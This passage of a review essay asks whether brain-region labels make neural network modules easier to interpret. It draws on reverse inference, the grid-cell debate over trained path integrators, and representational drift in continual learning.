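In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) concludes from the chip study that designers should specify a network's modules before training instead of looking for them afterwards. The proposed system includes a visual pathway, an episodic memory based on a transformer, and a gate modelled on the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. But the designers of the 6502 chip had also specified its modules, and the study's methods still failed, so a specification helps only people who have it. Those designers had also fixed what each circuit computes,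 whereas the designer of a neural network fixes the wiring and leaves the computation to training. Béna and Goodman showed that modules can have separate wiring without developing separate functions.

Seol's labels also conflict with those in other work. Seol compares the transformer as a whole to the hippocampus, while many researchers compare its weights to the neocortex and only its context window to the hippocampus. We would expect the weights to hold single episodes under Seol's label, but general knowledge under the other.

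### From activity back to function

Even a perfect match with a brain region might not identify a module's function, because most regions have several. Inferring a mental process from activity in a region is called reverse inference, and the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack published an influential critique of it in 2006. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* gives the example of the amygdala. Pictures of fearful faces reliably activate it, but learning, surprise and attention do too, so activity there doesn't show that someone is afraid. *Cognitive and Neural Correlates of Mathematical Giftedness in Adults and Children* notes that researchers have linked the intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the back of the brain, to number processing, working memory and attention, among other things. Naming a module after it wouldn't show which of these functions the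 module performs.

*Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* expresses the problem with Bayes' theorem:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

Suppose that 10% of the experiments in a database involve fear, and that the amygdala is active in 80% of those and 30% of the others. The amygdala is then active in 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 35% of all experiments, and the probability that an experiment with amygdala activity involves fear is 0.08 / 0.35, or 23%. The table shows how this probability changes as the other numbers vary. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

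| Experiments that involve fear | Active when fear is involved | Active otherwise | Probability of fear, given activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 30% | 23% |
| 10% | 80% | 2% | 82% |
| 50% | 80% | 30% | 73% |

Reverse inference therefore works if the region is selective for a mental process or if the task already makes that process likely. *When fixing problems kills personal development* argues that some such inferences are valid, but it also describes a well-known failure. Many researchers took activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain, as a sign of mental conflict, until others showed that effort without conflict activates the same area. One remedy is to combine many studies. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* used a large collection of scans to test how accurately a program could identify mental processes from brain activity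 across different experiments.

Researchers who study artificial networks can do this more easily because they can run a network on thousands of unrelated inputs and count how often a module responds to inputs that don't match its label. These counts give them the third column of the table. To claim that MiCRo's logic expert handles difficulty in general, they would need to know how it responds to hard problems without any mathematics and to easy problems with plenty of it. They could then use those measurements to describe the expert directly, and the name of a brain network would add little.

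### Similar activity with a different cause

Two brains can also do the same job in different ways. Krakauer and colleagues describe how barn owls locate sounds. A sound reaches the nearer ear first. Nerve fibres of different lengths delay the signals from the two ears by different amounts, and certain cells fire only when both signals arrive together. Which cell fires indicates the direction of the sound. Gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm and a different circuit, so naming part of a gerbil's brain after its counterpart in the owl would correctly identify its job but imply the wrong mechanism.

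Similar activity patterns are stronger evidence for an analogy between a network and a brain region than a similar function is, but they can also mislead, as a dispute over grid cells shows. A grid cell fires at places in a room that form a hexagonal pattern. Some researchers trained recurrent networks on path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements, and found units with similar patterns. This suggested that brains have grid cells because they need to do path integration.

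Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) by training networks with a wide range of settings. The networks almost always learned path integration but almost never developed grid-like units. Grids appeared when the researchers chose and finely tuned a particular kind of target for the network's output. Schaeffer and colleagues add in a poster that the resulting units lacked key properties of biological grid cells.

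The target matters because the networks don't output a position directly. They have to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, and the experimenter chooses the shape of that activity. Suppose each place cell's activity is a narrow bump centred on one spot, minus a bump twice as wide with the same total. The strength with which this target favours a pattern that repeats across the room at frequency k is

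strength = exp(−k²/2) − exp(−2k²)

where the narrow bump has a width of 1. This is zero at k = 0 and highest at k = 0.96, which corresponds to a pattern that repeats every 6.5 units. Doubling the width of both bumps doubles that distance. With the narrow bump alone, the strength is exp(−k²/2), which is highest at k = 0, so the target favours no repeating pattern. The experimenter's choice of target therefore determines both whether a repeating pattern is favoured and how far apart its peaks are.

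Sorscher, Mel and colleagues defend the trained networks in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. Their theory explains when hexagonal patterns form, with important roles for non-negative firing rates and for targets that have a central peak surrounded by a dip. They also report that trained networks fit recordings from real cells significantly better than hand-designed models do. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) reply in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that researchers insert the grids separately, through mechanisms unrelated to path integration. A companion paper, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, concludes that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

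The two sides agree that the details of the target matter, but disagree about whether real brains have a similar target. A better fit to the recordings can't settle this, because a network with a well-chosen target would fit them whether or not the brain uses the same one. The dispute also doesn't rule out path integration as part of the explanation. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories about what grid cells are for, favours those that combine path integration with an efficient code for position.

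The same caution applies to the match Sourati and colleagues reported between specialised language models and brain systems, since a model and a brain could both track a story's topic but process it differently. An intervention that disrupted both in the same way would be better evidence. Resemblance is the weakest evidence when designers build it in, as with HiCL's "grid cell" layer.

### Would a more brain-like network be easier to read?

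One reason to expect this is that brain regions recur from one brain to another. The substantia nigra, a small region involved in movement, has much the same location and function in different people, and even in different species. Seol makes a similar case for the cortex, citing an atlas in which the borders of areas vary between people but remain regular enough to compare. Studying one brain therefore helps neuroscientists understand others. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee the same consistency across artificial networks. Cook and colleagues' networks, for example, developed consistent routes only under added pressures, so an explanation of one ordinarily trained network might not transfer to another.

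In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) propose a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer. They list interpretability among the possible benefits, and want researchers to apply neuroscience methods to AI systems and AI methods to neuroscience. But they advise against copying the brain wholesale, partly because it has flaws, and warn that it is hard to predict which of the brain's properties matter for safety.

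For readability, the most promising candidates are modular wiring, sparse activity or connections, and spatial embedding, which gives every unit a position and makes long connections costly. Training can include the cost of connections by minimising

error + λ × Σ |wᵢⱼ| × dᵢⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between units i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and λ sets the importance of short wiring. A connection across ten units of distance then costs ten times as much as an equally strong one across a single unit. This encourages units that work together to be close together, which gives a researcher a smaller area to search and fewer long paths to trace. It doesn't tell the researcher what the cluster computes.

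In *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) propose adding actions, a hierarchy of reusable parts and an episodic memory to large models, which they expect to make the models safer and more interpretable. But Bhandarkar and McClelland's distributed network suggests that making an episodic memory more like the brain's can make it harder to interpret.

There is also a case for keeping networks as they are, because researchers can study them closely. They can record every unit, run the same input twice, change one weight and undo the change. They can also calculate how a small change anywhere would affect the answer, which made attribution patching practical for millions of neurons. Lindsay points out that nobody has this degree of access to even the simplest animal. A network that communicated in brief spikes, as brain cells do, would be more biological but harder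 to analyse with these methods, because a spike either happens or doesn't, so small changes have no smooth effect. The uniformity that Seol criticises is also useful, since a tool that works on one transformer layer usually works on the next, while a system made of five different kinds of module might need five sets of tools.

The brain regions whose names are most informative about what they do may also be the least relevant to continual learning. According to an article in the magazine Asterisk about the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, he divides the brain into a "steering subsystem", mostly hardwired by evolution, and a "learning subsystem", which includes the neocortex and hippocampus. The article describes the neocortex as fairly uniform, with much of its function depending on experience, whereas Seol regards it as a mosaic of areas built for different work. If Byrnes's picture is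 right, a region's name is most informative for the hardwired parts, whose jobs are much the same in everyone. Brain-inspired continual learners mostly copy the learning parts, and we might learn from such a part's name how it learns, but not what it has learned.

Brains are also harder to rearrange than artificial networks. A cell in one area can't grow a new connection to a distant area whenever that would help, so functions tend to stay where they are. Most artificial networks also have a fixed set of connections, but they can still learn very different functions by changing the weights, so fixed wiring alone doesn't keep functions in place. Engineers can restrict what passes between modules to a few signals that people can check, as Shan and colleagues did, and this restriction is equally useful whether or not brains have anything like it.

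No one has directly tested whether brain labels help people understand a network. MiCRo doesn't include a control that splits the network in a way that doesn't come from neuroscience. That control would show whether brain-based modules are special, but researchers could also test the labels themselves. They could give two groups of people the same network and measurements, labeling the modules with brain names for one group and neutral letters for the other. Each group would then predict what happens when someone disables a module or gives the network an unfamiliar task. The brain names would be harmful if they made people more confident but no more accurate.

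### When the code changes and the behaviour doesn't

A label that is correct today may be wrong after more learning. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that the responses of individual brain cells gradually change even when an animal's surroundings and behaviour stay the same. It defines this representational drift as a lasting change in how a network represents a task without a change in performance on it, which excludes temporary fluctuations and catastrophic forgetting.

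A network with two hidden units shows how this can happen. At first, a picture of a dog produces the activity (1, 0) and a picture of a cat produces (0, 1). The output is the first unit's activity minus the second's, so it is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. After more training, dogs produce (0, 1) and cats produce (1, 0), and the output weights have changed so that the output is the second unit's activity minus the first's. The answers are the same, but the label "dog detector" would now be wrong for the first unit. Representational similarity analysis would also miss the swap, because it compares only the distances between activity patterns.

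Researchers have observed drift in rodents, monkeys, people, songbirds and zebrafish. But bats that fly fixed routes have very stable spatial codes, and some face-selective cells in monkeys keep their preferences for months. Drift tends to be slow in sensory and motor regions and fastest in the hippocampus, where repeated visits to the same place speed it up. A large group of cells often encodes fairly stable information even as the individual cells change. Labels on single units might therefore go out of date soonest in a module that behaved like a real hippocampus.

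Whether an artificial network can drift depends partly on how it avoids forgetting. The table follows van der Veldt and colleagues' classification.

| Method | Can codes for old tasks drift while performance holds? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Separate or frozen parts for each task | No | Follows from the design |
| Penalties for changing important weights | Very little | Experiment found stable codes |
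| Changes only in directions that don't affect old tasks | Yes | Experiment found changing codes |
| Replay | Yes | Experiment found changing codes |
| Replay combined with resetting weights or adding noise | Probably | Hypothesis |

Replay lets the codes in earlier layers drift because later layers can adjust to the change, as the output weights did in the example. This puts the two hopes for brain-inspired learning in conflict, because replay works much better than weight penalties in the class-incremental setting, but penalties do more to preserve old codes. An engineer who chooses a method only for its accuracy may have to check the network's labels more often.

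Labels on whole modules may stay accurate longer than labels on units. MiCRo's routers kept sending similar material to the same experts through a long final stage of training, even though training could have changed the units inside them. It is unclear how new learning affects the rate of drift. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite one study suggesting that additional tasks could accelerate drift in artificial networks, and another in which exposing mice to new surroundings slowed it. They regard drift as a by-product of learning new things while maintaining old skills, and see no obvious benefit to stability, so engineers needn't imitate it.

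A system that keeps learning will also form concepts that nobody had in mind when they labelled its parts. Byrnes's theory addresses the same problem in the brain. In Asterisk's example, a person feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. The hardwired circuits that help produce the shame contain no concept of a scientist and no advance information about which cells will come to represent one. Byrnes proposes that the brain has "Thought Assessors", circuits that learn to predict what the hardwired system is about to do. As a person's concepts change, these circuits can learn which new patterns predict shame, laughter or fear. The article describes the theory's details as far from validated.

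Engineers could monitor a continual learner in a similar way, by training a small program to predict a known quantity, such as which task the network is doing, from its internal activity. They would need to retrain the program regularly because internal codes can drift, as Hummos's context values did. After each stage of learning, they could also repeat the ablations and run the same set of inputs to see which codes had changed. If each stage had a 5% chance of making a given label permanently wrong, the label would have only a 36% chance of still being right after 20 stages. Regular checks would catch such errors, but only for the quantities someone had thought to measure. A new concept that affected none of those quantities would go unnoticed, and its module would keep the same brain-region label.
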